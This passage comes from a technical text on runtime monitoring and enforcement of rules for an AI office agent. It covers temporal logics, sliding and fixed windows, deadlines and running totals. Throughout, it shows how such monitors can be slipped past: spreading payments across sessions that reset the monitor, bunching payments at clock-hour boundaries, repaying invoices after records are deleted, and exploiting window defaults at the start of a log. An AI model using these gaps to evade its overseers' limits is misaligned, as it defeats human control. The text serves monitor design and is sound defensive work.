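A monitor that restarts with every session shortens the history in the same way, even if nobody edits the formula. Suppose an agent makes four payments of 4,500 euros in a morning session and four more in an afternoon session. Each session passes because its total of 18,000 euros is within the daily limit of 20,000, but the day's total is 36,000. The formula for the daily limit is correct, but the monitor has evaluated it on two short traces instead of one long one. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) reports that, in a small benchmark,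 a language model with a bounded memory carried across sessions detected more harm spread over several sessions than one that judged each session separately or one that reread the full log.

### Carrying a summary of history forward

The firm could save the morning's total and load it when the afternoon session begins. The monitor would then block the first afternoon payment, which would bring the total to 22,500 euros.

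When a rule is written as a formula, formula progression produces a remaining formula that can be saved between sessions. Suppose the 72-hour rule is in force, the agent makes its only payment in hour 10, and the session ends after that hour with no receipt. The remaining formula is F[0,47] receipt ∧ G[0,13](pay → F[0,48] receipt). The first part is the open deadline for the receipt, and the second covers the 14 hours in which new payments still count. A monitor restarted without it would lose the deadline and begin a new 24-hour period. Kosaian and colleagues used a proof assistant to verify progression for mission-time LTL and corrected several errors in the earlier handwritten proofs.

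| Rule | What the monitor must carry forward | Effect of restarting |
|---|---|---|
| No payment before an approval | whether an approval has occurred | reports a violation when the agent pays on an approval from an earlier session |
| Every payment receipted within 48 hours | the time of the oldest payment still without a receipt | drops open deadlines |
| At most 20,000 euros per calendar day | today's total | allows up to 20,000 euros in each session |
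| At most 20,000 euros in any 24 hours | the time and amount of each payment in the past 24 hours | allows up to 20,000 euros in each session |
| No invoice paid twice | the number of every invoice paid so far | allows the agent to pay old invoices again |

Restarting can thus cause false alarms as well as missed violations.

A finite summary suffices if all possible histories fall into finitely many groups, and any two histories in the same group get the same verdict under every continuation. The monitor then has to remember only the group. This is always possible for LTLf formulas, because each one translates into a deterministic automaton with finitely many states. However, *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) notes that the number of states can be doubly exponential in the length of a formula with future operators.

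LTLf can't express some rules that need very little memory to enforce. To enforce "every second payment needs a second signature", a monitor needs one bit, which records whether the number of payments so far is odd or even, but LTLf has no general way to count in twos. De Giacomo and Vardi add regular expressions to the logic so that it can express such rules, and the worst-case complexity of reasoning about formulas stays in the same class.

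The daily limit has a finite summary because the monitor can treat all totals above 20,000 euros alike. In whole cents, that leaves about two million possible values, which fit in 21 bits. For rules about time windows, memory also depends on how often events arrive. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that, for several common patterns over numerical signals, bounded memory is enough if the inner parts have finite horizons and readings come at least a fixed time apart. Similarly, if payments are at least a minute apart, a monitor for the limit over any 24 hours stores at most 1,440 of them.

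Rules that compare values at different steps can be harder still. In *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces*, Felli, Montali and colleagues (2022) give the example of an auction in which a suspicious bid exceeds the previous price by at least 20 per cent. Checking a recorded bid takes one multiplication, but deciding whether a verdict is permanent requires reasoning about every possible continuation. They prove that no algorithm can decide this for all such rules. An algorithm can decide it if a rule compares values only within a single step, or if the rule meets a condition they call *finite summary*, under which finitely many constraints can represent all the relevant histories.

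A summary that is enough for a verdict may not be enough for an investigation. The day's total doesn't show which payments made it up, and a remaining formula doesn't show how the agent met the parts that have disappeared. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) therefore tracks whether each part of a formula is true, false or open at every step, though the resulting record can grow with the run.

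To enforce a ban on paying an invoice twice, a monitor must be able to recognize every invoice the agent has paid, so no fixed amount of memory is enough if the number of different invoices is unlimited. If the firm deletes invoice numbers after a year to save space, the agent can pay the same invoice again in the thirteenth month.

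## Deadlines, time windows and limits on how often an agent acts

The firm might require the office agent to confirm every cancellation within 24 hours, wait more than ten minutes between deletions, and make at most three payments in any hour. The bounded operators in the previous section counted positions in a trace, which measures time only if the positions are evenly spaced. An agent's events are unevenly spaced, since it may make ten tool calls in a second and then none all weekend.

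Metric temporal logic (MTL), which Koymans introduced in 1990, is LTL with time bounds on its operators. Each event i has a timestamp τᵢ, and timestamps never decrease along a trace. The basic operator is "until" with an interval I. The formula φ U_I ψ is true at event i when there is a later event j such that

- the delay τⱼ − τᵢ lies in I,
- ψ is true at j, and
- φ is true at every event strictly between i and j.

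F_I φ abbreviates "true U_I φ", and G_I φ abbreviates ¬F_I ¬φ. The operators S_I and O_I are the past counterparts of U_I and F_I. All these timed operators skip the current event, as is standard in MTL. Operators without a bound keep their earlier meaning.

The rule that every cancellation must be confirmed within 24 hours is written G(cancel → F[0,24h] confirm). The cooling-off rule, which forbids a second deletion within 10 minutes of the first, is G(delete → ¬F[0,10min] delete). Its past form, G(delete → ¬O[0,10min] delete), is one a gatekeeper can check before it allows a deletion. F and O exclude the present moment here, because otherwise every deletion would violate the rule by itself.

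### Two readings of time

The definition above is the *event-based* reading, which evaluates formulas only at events. The *continuous* reading evaluates them at every moment. There, φ U_I ψ is true at time t when ψ is true at some later time t′ with t′ − t in I, and φ is true at every moment in between. The atom for an action is true only at the instant of the action. In *TEMPORA*, Akshay, Contractor and colleagues (2025) describe the system as being observed constantly in the continuous reading and only at its own steps in the event-based one.

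*On the Expressiveness of TPTL and MTL* (Bouyer, Chevalier and Markey, 2005) gives a small example where the two readings differ. Suppose the agent reads mail at 0 and 1.1 hours and sends a confirmation at exactly 2 hours. At time 0, F[2h,2h] confirm is true in both readings. But F[1h,1h] F[1h,1h] confirm is true only in the continuous reading. It is false in the other reading because the trace has no event at 1 hour where the inner formula could be true.

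Bouyer and colleagues concluded that the continuous reading can express strictly more than the event-based one. That is correct if no two events share a timestamp. Foughali (2026), in *Revisiting the expressiveness of Metric Temporal Logic*, shows that otherwise each reading can express rules that the other can't. Suppose a log with whole-second timestamps records an approval and a payment in the same second. An event-based formula can distinguish which came first, but no formula in the continuous reading can, because both atoms are true at that instant.

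Agents that issue several tool calls in parallel will produce logs in which events share a timestamp. In the continuous reading, two deletions with the same timestamp merge into one moment at which `delete` is true, so the cooling-off rule misses them. The event-based rule catches them because a delay of 0 lies in [0,10min]. If someone writes the interval as (0,10min] to exclude the first deletion itself, the event-based rule misses them too.

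Under the event-based reading, a monitor can't detect a missed deadline until the next event arrives. In past form, the deadline for cancellations is G ¬(¬confirm S(24h,∞) cancel), which means that no event comes more than 24 hours after a cancellation that is still unconfirmed. If the agent cancels an order and then does nothing for a week, the monitor cannot evaluate the formula until the week is over, so it reports the violation six days late. The usual remedy is a timer that adds "tick" events to the trace.

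### Fixed and sliding windows

The simplest way to limit payments to three an hour is a counter that resets at the start of each clock hour, but this can allow six payments within two minutes. The agent could pay at 9:59:00, 9:59:20 and 9:59:40, and again at 10:00:10, 10:00:30 and 10:00:50, without exceeding three payments in either clock hour.

A *sliding* window has no fixed starting point. The fourth payment, at 10:00:10, breaks the rule "no four payments in any 60 minutes" because the three earlier payments are all less than two minutes old. A 60-minute period can overlap at most two clock hours, so the fixed limit guarantees at most six payments in any 60 minutes. To guarantee at most three with a fixed window, the firm could allow only one payment per clock hour.

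It is tempting to write the sliding rule in MTL by nesting three bounded operators:

G ¬(pay ∧ F[0,60min](pay ∧ F[0,60min](pay ∧ F[0,60min] pay)))

Each bound starts at the preceding payment, so the bounds add up, and the formula forbids some sets of four payments spread over as much as three hours. Cutting each bound to 20 minutes corrects the total, but the formula then misses bursts in which any gap is longer than 20 minutes.

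| Payments | Three per clock hour | Three in any 60 minutes | Nested, 60 minutes each | Nested, 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the six around 10:00 | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| 9:00, 9:50, 10:40, 11:30 | passes | passes | **fails** | passes |
| 9:05, 9:06, 9:07, 9:50 | fails | fails | fails | **passes** |

If all timestamps are whole minutes, we can write one formula for each way of dividing the hour. For each pair of whole numbers a and b with a + b ≤ 60, the formula forbids a payment followed by a second exactly a minutes later, a third b minutes after that, and a fourth within the remaining 60 − a − b minutes. This takes 1,891 formulas, or about 6.5 million if timestamps are in seconds.

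### Clock variables and counting operators

Timed propositional temporal logic (TPTL) solves the problem by bringing back a restricted form of the clock variables that Pnueli left out. The prefix "x." starts a clock at the current event, and a later condition such as x ≤ 60 tests how much time has passed since then. The sliding rule becomes

G x.(pay → ¬XF(pay ∧ XF(pay ∧ XF(pay ∧ x ≤ 60)))).

All three later payments now share one clock, which starts at the first payment.

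Steps that share a deadline raise the same difficulty. Suppose the agent must refund the customer and then confirm, both within two hours of a cancellation. MTL's F[0,2h](refund ∧ F[0,2h] confirm) allows up to four hours. In TPTL the requirement is x.F(refund ∧ F(confirm ∧ x ≤ 2)). Alur and Henzinger had conjectured that MTL can't express such rules. Bouyer and colleagues found that whether it can depends on the time model.

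In the event-based reading, the conjecture is true for MTL with future operators only. For any candidate formula, Bouyer and colleagues construct two traces on which the formula has the same truth value, although only one satisfies the rule. After the start, neither trace has any events until shortly before the two-hour mark, so there is no intermediate event from which to measure a shorter delay.

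In the continuous reading, MTL can express this rule by splitting it into three cases:

- F[0,1h] refund ∧ F[1h,2h] confirm, where the steps fall in different hours.
- F[0,1h](refund ∧ F[0,1h] confirm), where the refund falls in the first hour and the confirmation follows within an hour.
- F[0,1h](F[0,1h] refund ∧ F[1h,1h] confirm), which covers two steps in the second hour. It measures from the moment exactly one hour before the confirmation, when there may be no event at all.

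TPTL is still stronger than MTL in continuous time. Bouyer and colleagues prove that MTL can't express another rule there, x.F(a ∧ x ≤ 1 ∧ G(x ≤ 1 → ¬b)), which requires an a within the first time unit and no b after it in that unit.

With past operators, F[0,2h](confirm ∧ O refund) is enough to express the refund rule at the start of a trace. For a cancellation later in the trace, this formula would also accept a refund made before it. *On Expressive Powers of Timed Logics* (2011) proves that event-based MTL with past operators still can't express everything TPTL can.

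The other fix is to add operators that count. Hirshfeld and Rabinovich (2007), in *Expressiveness of Metric modalities for continuous time*, define Cₙ(φ) to mean that φ is true at n or more moments within the next time unit. They prove that a continuous-time logic with "until", "since", "within the next unit" and "within the last unit" cannot express even C₂. That logic is as expressive as MITL, the part of MTL without exact delays such as [1h,1h].

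In the proof, the unit is one hour and the agent pays every 40 minutes, starting at midnight. Every formula of the logic eventually settles into one of four patterns: always true, always false, true exactly at the payments, or true exactly between them. The atom `pay` has one of these patterns, and applying any operator to formulas that have them eventually gives one of the four again. But "at least two payments in the next hour" fits none of them. At 0:10 it is false, because only the payment at 0:40 falls within the next hour. At 1:10 it is true, because of the payments at 1:20 and 2:00. Both times fall between payments, and the property keeps alternating this way forever.

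Hirshfeld and Rabinovich also show that each larger n adds expressive power. If the time line has no beginning, no finite set of operators definable in their background logic can express every Cₙ, even if the definitions can use fractions of a time unit.

The proofs that C₂ and each larger Cₙ add expressive power depend on using whole numbers as time constants. *Expressive Completeness for Metric Temporal Logic* (Hunter, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2012) proves that with fractions as constants, continuous-time MTL with "until" and "since" can express everything that first-order logic can express about order and fixed delays, including counting. This doesn't conflict with the result about finite sets, because each fraction supplies another timed operator. *When is Metric Temporal Logic Expressively Complete?* (Hunter, 2012) shows that adding the counting operators has a similar effect.

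Madnani, Krishna and Pandya (2015), in *Metric Temporal Logic with Counting*, find that counting operators make MTL with future operators more expressive over finite event-based traces. According to *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018), counting operators add no expressiveness to event-based MTL if every trace ends before a fixed time. All these theorems concern operators that can appear anywhere in a formula, so a particular rate limit may still translate into MTL, as the 1,891 formulas show for whole minutes.

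Counting operators also need care at the start of a log. SOLOIST, a specification language based on a field study of requirements for online services, has an operator that compares the number of events in the previous K time units with a limit. *Trace checking of Metric Temporal Logic with Aggregating Modalities using MapReduce* (Bianculli, Ghezzi and Krstić, 2018) defines this operator as false until K time units have passed. With K = 60 minutes, "at most three payments" is therefore false throughout the first hour, even if the agent pays only once. "Not four or more payments" looks equivalent but is true throughout that hour, even if the agent pays a hundred times. If the log restarts with each session, this second rule doesn't limit payments in the first hour of any session.

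SOLOIST can also limit the average number of events per hour. A limit of three payments per hour, averaged over ten hours, allows up to 30 payments in total, and the agent can make all 30 in one minute.

Before using a set of timed rules, the firm may want to test whether they contradict each other. No algorithm can do this for all of MTL on infinite traces. An algorithm exists for finite event-based traces, but in the worst case it needs far more computation than any computer can do. The test becomes manageable if the rules avoid exact delays, which is why tools such as TEMPORA concentrate on MITL. The sliding limit is also manageable to test because its clock has only a one-sided bound. *Satisfiability Checking of Multi-Variable TPTL with Unilateral Intervals Is PSPACE-Complete* (2023) shows that testing such formulas needs only polynomial memory, even though they can express more than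 MITL.

### What LTL cannot count

LTL can count up to any fixed number, as in the formula against a fifth payment, but like LTLf it can't distinguish odd from even. Wolper proved in 1983 that a formula with n "next" operators is either true on all traces with k payments, one audit and then payments forever, where k is greater than n, or false on all of them. These values of k include odd and even numbers, so no LTL formula can require an even number of payments before the audit.

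Adding clocks doesn't remove this limit. In *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) give "every other action is a b" as an example of a rule that TPTL can't express. MTL and LTL can't express it either. They add recursion to their own timed logic, which can then express the rule.

LTL also can't compare two counts that have no upper limit. Suppose managers can approve payments in advance, and the agent's payments so far must never outnumber the approvals so far. If the automaton for an LTL formula has m states, then at least two of the traces with 0, 1, …, m approvals lead to the same state. Call their numbers of approvals i and j, where i < j. If j payments follow, the automaton either accepts both traces or rejects both, but only the one with j approvals follows the rule. A gatekeeper can still enforce the rule with a counter for approvals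 minus payments, as long as the counter can grow as needed.

### Memory

A monitor for a sliding limit of n actions must store the times of the last n actions. When the agent proposes a payment under the three-payment rule, the monitor looks up the third most recent payment and reports a violation if it is at most 60 minutes old. The memory needed doesn't depend on the length of the run, but it grows with the limit. With 64-bit timestamps, a limit of three takes 192 bits, and a limit of 10,000 calls an hour takes 80 kilobytes. A fixed window with the same limit of 10,000 needs only a 14-bit counter. A limit that several agents share also requires shared storage.

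The firm can save memory by keeping one count per minute and adding up the current minute and the 60 before it. This never lets a violation through, but it may block an action for up to a minute too long.

The cooling-off rule takes less computation to check. Akshay and colleagues translate past operators in the event-based reading into small automata, and an operator with a bound such as [0,10min] needs one clock and two states. For a window from a to b in the past, the number of clocks grows with a/(b − a), so a narrow window far back in time needs many clocks.

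The memory needed to check a deadline depends on whether the interval starts at zero. Under F[0,24h] confirm, a single confirmation settles every open cancellation, so it is enough to store the time of the oldest one, as with receipts. Under F[1h,24h] confirm, a confirmation at noon doesn't settle cancellations made after 11:00, and there may be any number of those. Amara and colleagues note that no fixed amount of memory is enough for such rules in general, unless we assume a limit on how often events occur.

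### Which timed rules a monitor can decide

Amara and colleagues call a formula *violation-monitorable* if some monitor catches every violation after a finite part of the run and never raises a false alarm. They define *satisfaction-monitorable* the same way for satisfactions. Both definitions are stricter than Bauer and colleagues' definition of monitorability, which only requires that a verdict always remains possible.

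A simple test on the formula's wording is provably enough. The formula is first written with only "not", "and" and "until", so that F φ becomes "true U φ" and G φ becomes ¬(true U ¬φ). The test ignores every "next" and every "until" with a finite upper time bound, then counts the negations around each remaining "until".

| Remaining "until" operators | A monitor can catch |
|---|---|
| none | every violation and every satisfaction |
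| all inside an odd number of negations | every violation |
| all inside an even number of negations | every satisfaction |
| some of each | no guarantee from this test |

The only "until" left in the deadline rule comes from the outer G and is inside one negation. A monitor can therefore catch every missed deadline but, as with the receipt deadline, can never confirm compliance. The same is true of the cooling-off rule and, under the corresponding test for TPTL, of the sliding limit, regardless of the depth of nesting.

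A time bound in one part of a rule doesn't make the whole rule monitorable. Take G(cancel → F[2d,5d](refund ∧ F confirm)), which requires the agent to refund an order two to five days after it is cancelled and eventually confirm the refund. If G is written as ¬F¬, its F is under one negation, while the F before "confirm" is under two. A monitor can report a missing refund after day five, but it can never report a missing confirmation, because the confirmation has no deadline. If the firm adds one, the monitor can report both.

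### Why a gatekeeper cannot enforce a deadline

Schneider pointed out that a monitor can't stop time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2013) builds this into the theory of enforcement by separating events a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. To enforce a rule, the mechanism must be able to prevent the event that would make a violation certain.

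Rate limits and cooling-off rules meet this condition, because the event that breaks them is an action, such as a payment or a deletion, which the gatekeeper can block. A deadline is different because it is broken when the clock advances past it. For example, the rule G(cancel → F[0,24h] confirm) requires a confirmation within 24 hours of each cancellation. This is a safety property, and a monitor with a timer detects each violation as soon as the 24 hours are over, but a gatekeeper that can only block actions has no action to block at that point.

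The firm can replace the deadline with a stricter rule about actions, such as allowing a cancellation only when the agent submits the confirmation with it. It can also let the gatekeeper send a standard confirmation when time is running out, but the gatekeeper would then be taking actions as well as filtering them.

A gatekeeper can even cause a missed deadline. Suppose the agent may send at most three emails in any 24 hours and must confirm each cancellation by email within 24 hours. A customer cancels at 9:00, and the agent sends three newsletters at 9:05, 9:06 and 9:07. The gatekeeper will now block all emails until after 9:05 the next day, but the confirmation is due by 9:00. As with the unpaid invoice and the freeze, neither rule has been broken yet, but no continuation can satisfy both. A gatekeeper that evaluated the two rules together would have blocked the third newsletter to leave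 one email for the confirmation, though the agent would still have had to send the confirmation.

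## Signal temporal logic and running totals

A limit of three payments an hour applies equally to payments of 10 euros and 4,500 euros. Rules about amounts need atoms that contain numbers, and rules about running totals also need a way to add those numbers.

### Numbers instead of true and false

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies timed operators to real-valued quantities. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, combined a bounded part of MITL with a fixed translation from real values to true-or-false atoms. An atom has the form f(x) ≥ c, where x stands for the readings at one moment, f turns them into a single number, and c is a constant. The grammar is

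φ ::= f(x) ≥ c | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U_I φ₂

and F_I and G_I are abbreviations, as in MTL. Maler and Ničković later gave the example of a signal that must always stay between −6 and 6. After each trigger it must also come between −1 and 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. In STL this is G(|x| < 6) ∧ G(trigger → F[0,600] G[0,300] |x| < 1).

The examples below use equal time steps, and an interval that contains 0 includes the present moment. Definitions of "until" vary. Suppose an account must stay frozen until an audit that takes place 5 to 10 days from now. The freeze must start today under the definition in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), but it can start as late as day 5 under the definition in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026).

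Fainekos and Pappas in 2009, and Donzé and Maler in 2010, gave formulas a *robustness* as well as a truth value. This is a number for how far a trace is from the opposite verdict, computed from the inside out:

- f(x) ≥ c has robustness f(x) − c.
- ¬φ has the robustness of φ with the sign reversed.
- "And" takes the smaller value of its two parts, and "or" takes the larger.
- G_I φ takes the smallest value of φ in the interval, and F_I φ takes the largest.
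- For φ U_I ψ, consider each moment t′ in the interval, and take the smaller of ψ's value at t′ and φ's lowest value before t′. The robustness is the largest of these results.

Suppose the firm has two rules for its account balance b over five days. The balance must never fall below 1,000 euros, written G[0,4](b ≥ 1,000). If it is below 2,000 on any of the first three days, it must reach 3,000 within the next two days, written G[0,2](b ≥ 2,000 ∨ F[0,2] b ≥ 3,000).

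| Day | Balance | b ≥ 1,000 | b ≥ 2,000 | F[0,2] b ≥ 3,000 | Second rule, inside G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 500 | −200 | **500** |
| 2 | 1,400 | **400** | −600 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| 3 | 2,800 | 1,800 | | | |
| 4 | 5,200 | 4,200 | | | |

The first rule has robustness 400, set by day 2, and the second has robustness 500, set by day 1. If every balance were 501 euros lower, the second rule would fail, because day 1 would end at 1,999 euros and the balance would not reach 3,000 by day 3.

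*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) describes robustness as sound, meaning that a positive value implies that the trace satisfies the formula and a negative value implies that it doesn't. A value of 0 is compatible with either verdict. Soundness aside, the verdict is also guaranteed not to change if the value of every atom changes by less than the absolute value of the robustness. This guarantee can be too cautious. For example, the formula b ≥ 1,000 ∨ b < 1,000 is true for every value of b, but its robustness is only the distance between b and 1,000.

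### One breach or fifty

Two accounts must each hold at least 1,000 euros every day for a year. One falls to 900 euros on a single day, and the other on fifty days. Both have robustness −100, because G takes the smallest margin, however often it occurs. An account that falls to 899 euros once gets −101, which is worse than the score for fifty days at 900 euros.

Payments have the same problem. The 5,000-euro limit, G(amount ≤ 5,000), has a robustness of 500 whether the agent makes one payment of 4,500 euros or five payments of 4,500 euros each.

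Several researchers have replaced the minimum and maximum with sums or averages. Chen and colleagues point out that this can restrict how formulas use negation, or require special monitoring methods. A plain average would also let high balances on some days offset violations on others. An account that holds 5,000 euros on 364 days and 900 euros on one day has an average margin of almost 4,000 euros, even though it broke the rule that day.

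### Counting the time in breach

Chen and colleagues add an operator to the logic instead. In their Cumulative-Time STL, C^τ_I φ is true if φ is true at τ or more of the steps in the interval I. A rule that limits the number of bad steps is therefore written as a minimum number of good steps.

Their main example is a standard for solar installations and other small generators connected to the grid, IEEE 1547-2018. In any one-minute window, the voltage may exceed 1.7 times its nominal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in total. The standard also allows 3 milliseconds above 1.4 times nominal and 16 milliseconds above 1.3, and it forbids anything above 2. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a minute has 600,000 steps, of which 16 may be bad. Chen and colleagues write the rule as

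G[0,T] C^τ_[0,600000](v < 1.7), with τ = 600,000 − 16.

The interval from step 0 to step 600,000 contains 600,001 steps, so this formula allows 17 bad steps, or 1.7 milliseconds. Ending the interval at 599,999 corrects this.

The robustness of C^τ_I φ is the τ-th largest robustness of φ in the interval I, with τ rounded up if necessary. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, x must exceed 1 at four or more of seven steps, and its margins are 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, −1 and 4. They give the fourth largest margin as 4 and conclude that changes of less than 4 can't affect whether the formula holds. The fourth largest is actually 3. If every reading falls by 3.5, only three margins remain positive and the formula becomes false.

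If the firm allows, say, ten bad days a year, the operator distinguishes one breach from fifty. But its robustness doesn't measure how much of that allowance is left. Suppose a balance must be high enough on at least four days out of seven. A week with seven margins of 500 euros and a week with four margins of 500 and three of −100 both have robustness 500, even though the second week has used all three of its allowed bad days.

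### Whether the operator adds expressive power

Chen and colleagues state that neither STL nor any other temporal logic they know of can express cumulative-time requirements. They define their logic over discrete time, where STL can express them. Write φᵢ for F[i,i] φ, which means that φ is true exactly i steps from now. "At least two of the next three steps, counting this one" is then

(φ₀ ∧ φ₁) ∨ (φ₀ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (φ₁ ∧ φ₂).

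Any bounded window works the same way, with one "and" for each way of choosing τ steps. As evidence for their claim, Chen and colleagues describe two signals, one positive for 10 time units between times 0 and 20 and the other for 15. If each time unit is one step, "positive at 11 or more of these 21 steps" distinguishes the signals, and it expands into 352,716 "and" terms. The robustness is also the same, because the largest of the minimums over all groups of τ steps is the τ-th largest value.

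The operator's main advantage is that it shortens formulas. Written out this way, the 1.6-millisecond rule would have to exclude about 5 × 10⁸³ combinations of 17 bad steps. A translation that reuses shared parts needs only about ten million parts, but it is still far longer than the original formula.

The claim about other logics is also wrong. Chen and colleagues themselves cite signal convolution logic, which they say can express cumulative time with a suitable weighting function. An older counterexample is duration calculus, which Zhou, Hoare and Ravn introduced in 1991. It describes intervals instead of single moments, and its term ∫P stands for the total time that a state P holds within an interval, which Zhou calls accumulated presence time in *An introduction to duration calculus*. Zhou, Ravn and Hansen (1993) extended the logic in *An extended duration calculus for hybrid real-time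 systems*.

Its standard example is a gas burner that leaks whenever the valve is open and the flame is out. *A Survey on Temporal Logics* (2010) gives the requirement that in any interval of at least 60 seconds, gas may leak for at most one twentieth of the time:

ℓ ≥ 60 → 20 ∫Leak ≤ ℓ,

where ℓ is the length of the interval. In the design that *Towards Approximate Model Checking DC and PDC Specifications* (2012) describes, the burner closes the valve within one second of a leak and then keeps it closed for 30 seconds. A 60-second interval can then contain at most two seconds of leaking, and the rule allows three. Local rules can thus guarantee a cumulative one. For the office agent, a limit of 5,000 euros per payment and a wait of at least six hours between payments would keep each day's total within 20,000 euros, though this would also delay small payments.

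Duration calculus has a discrete version called QDDC. *Formalizing Timing Diagram Requirements in Discrete Duration Calulus* (Matteplackel, Pandya and Wakankar, 2017) uses it for hardware. In QDDC, "scount P" counts the steps in an interval at which P is true, and "slen" is the distance from the first step to the last. If `high` means that the voltage is above 1.7 times nominal, the grid rule is □(slen = 599,999 → scount high ≤ 16), where □ means "in every interval". Every QDDC formula translates into a deterministic finite automaton, but in the worst case the automaton is too large for any computer.

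### Adding up amounts

These operators count steps or seconds, and each one has the same weight. A spending limit has to weight each payment by its amount. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, add sums, counts, averages, minimums and maximums to metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), a timed logic with variables for data. They use it to express the rule that nobody may withdraw more than 10,000 dollars from a credit card account within 31 days:

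G ∀u ∀s. [SUMₐ a. O[0,31) withdraw(u, a)](s; u) → s ≤ 10,000

The part in square brackets adds up the amounts a that user u has withdrawn in the past 31 days, including now, and s is the total.

The logic collects *sets*, which contain each element only once. In an example by Basin and colleagues, Bob withdraws 9 dollars and 3 dollars, then another 3 dollars three days later. The formula gives a total of 12 dollars instead of 15 because the two 3-dollar withdrawals are identical entries. If the office agent makes five payments of 4,500 euros and the log records only the amounts, this method gives a total of 4,500 euros.

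The remedy is to make each entry unique, for instance with a payment number n. The firm's daily limit is then

G ∀s. [SUMₐ a, n. (¬newday S pay(n, a))](s) → s ≤ 20,000.

The "since" part selects the payments after which no new day has begun. At the fifth payment it selects five different pairs, so s is 22,500 and the formula is false. Using timestamps to make entries unique is riskier, because two payments can have the same timestamp.

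*Specification-Driven Predictive Business Process Monitoring* (2019) criticizes this loss of values and avoids it by collecting values in *bags*, which keep duplicates. Basin and colleagues had considered using bags for the whole logic and found that they conflict with ordinary logical laws. For example, if an entry appears twice in φ and once in ψ, it could reasonably appear either two or three times in "φ or ψ", and depending on the choice, some standard equivalences fail.

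Their prototype monitor checked such policies faster than the PostgreSQL database, but was slower than STREAM, a data-stream system, by less than a factor of ten. In *Formalization of an Optimized Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, Dardinier, Heimes and colleagues (2020) later used a proof assistant to verify a monitor for a related logic that also has aggregations.

### A running total as a variable

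Another approach is to compute the total outside the formula. Stream languages do this with equations that define new streams of values from the incoming ones. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring*, explain one of them, RTLola, which engineers have used to monitor unmanned aircraft. Adapting their equation for a running sum gives the daily limit:

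```
input amount: Int
input newday: Bool
output total := if newday then amount
                else total.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: 0) + amount
trigger total > 20000 "Daily limit exceeded"
```

Every event supplies both inputs, and the amount is 0 if the event is not a payment. The "offset" expression fetches the previous total, or 0 at the first event. RTLola accepts this equation because `total` depends only on its own past value. It can also determine in advance that the monitor needs to store only one earlier total.

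The limit is now G(total ≤ 20,000), which is an ordinary STL formula. Its robustness falls as payments accumulate. Four payments of 4,500 euros in a day give a robustness of 2,000 and five give −2,500, whereas the limit on single payments gave 500 in both cases. A gatekeeper can compute the new total before it allows a payment.

Choosing the right total is the difficult part. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (Hallé, 2017) distinguishes "hopping" windows, which never overlap, from sliding windows and from "latch" windows, which accumulate from the beginning of the stream. The table compares the three windows for six payments of 4,500 euros.

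| Payment | Total today (hopping) | Past 24 hours (sliding) | Since the start (latch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Monday 12:00 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Monday 15:00 | 13,500 | 13,500 | 13,500 |
| Monday 18:00 | 18,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Tuesday 9:00 | 4,500 | 22,500 | 22,500 |
| Tuesday 17:00 | 9,000 | 13,500 | 27,000 |
| **Robustness of G(total ≤ 20,000)** | 2,000 | −2,500 | −7,000 |

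To compute a sliding total, *Real-time Stream-based Monitoring* (Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2017) divides the window into equal slices and stores one sum per slice. If the monitor updates a 24-hour total every minute, it stores 1,440 sums, however many payments the agent makes. The method works for any aggregate computable from partial results, such as a sum or a maximum.

In RTLola, an "over_exactly" window returns a default value from the start of the log until the window's full length has passed. If the firm uses this window for the 24-hour total with a default of 0, the agent can spend any amount on the first day.

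### Why a total behaves differently from an average

Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023), in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, extend safety and liveness from rules to quantities. A quantity Φ assigns a value to every infinite trace, such as the total the agent ever spends. They imagine a "ghost monitor" that knows, after each event, which final values are still possible, and they ask which wrong claims about the final value it can eventually reject. For quantities that are numbers (or infinity), the definitions are as follows:

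- Φ is *safe* if some finite part of the trace refutes every wrong claim of the form "Φ is at least v". In symbols, whenever Φ(σ) < v, there is an i such that the supremum of Φ(σ[..i]β) over all continuations β is less than v.
- Φ is *co-safe* if the same is true of wrong claims of the form "Φ is at most v".
- Φ is *live* if, for every trace whose value is below the maximum, at least one wrong claim of the form "Φ is at least v" survives every finite part of the trace. *Co-live* is the counterpart for "at most".

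As with trace properties, every quantity splits into a safe quantity and a live quantity, and its value on each trace is the smaller of their two values.

If payments can't be negative, then once the agent has spent more than 20,000 euros, no later payment can bring the total back within that limit. Total spending is therefore co-safe, and the remaining budget, 20,000 minus the total, is safe. Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) prove in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* that a quantity is safe exactly when, for every v, the traces with a value of at least v form a safety property. So a ceiling on total spending is a safety property whatever its level.

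This argument fails for the final total if there are refunds, as it did for the closing balance. It still holds for a rule about the *highest* total reached so far, because refunds can't lower that maximum.

A long-run average is both live and co-live. Henzinger and colleagues show this for the average time a system takes to respond to requests, and average spending works the same way. The agent can make up for any amount of early spending by stopping, and the average then approaches zero. If it keeps spending, the average can end up at any level. Therefore, no finite record can refute a claim about the long-run average unless the claim is impossible, such as that the average is negative.

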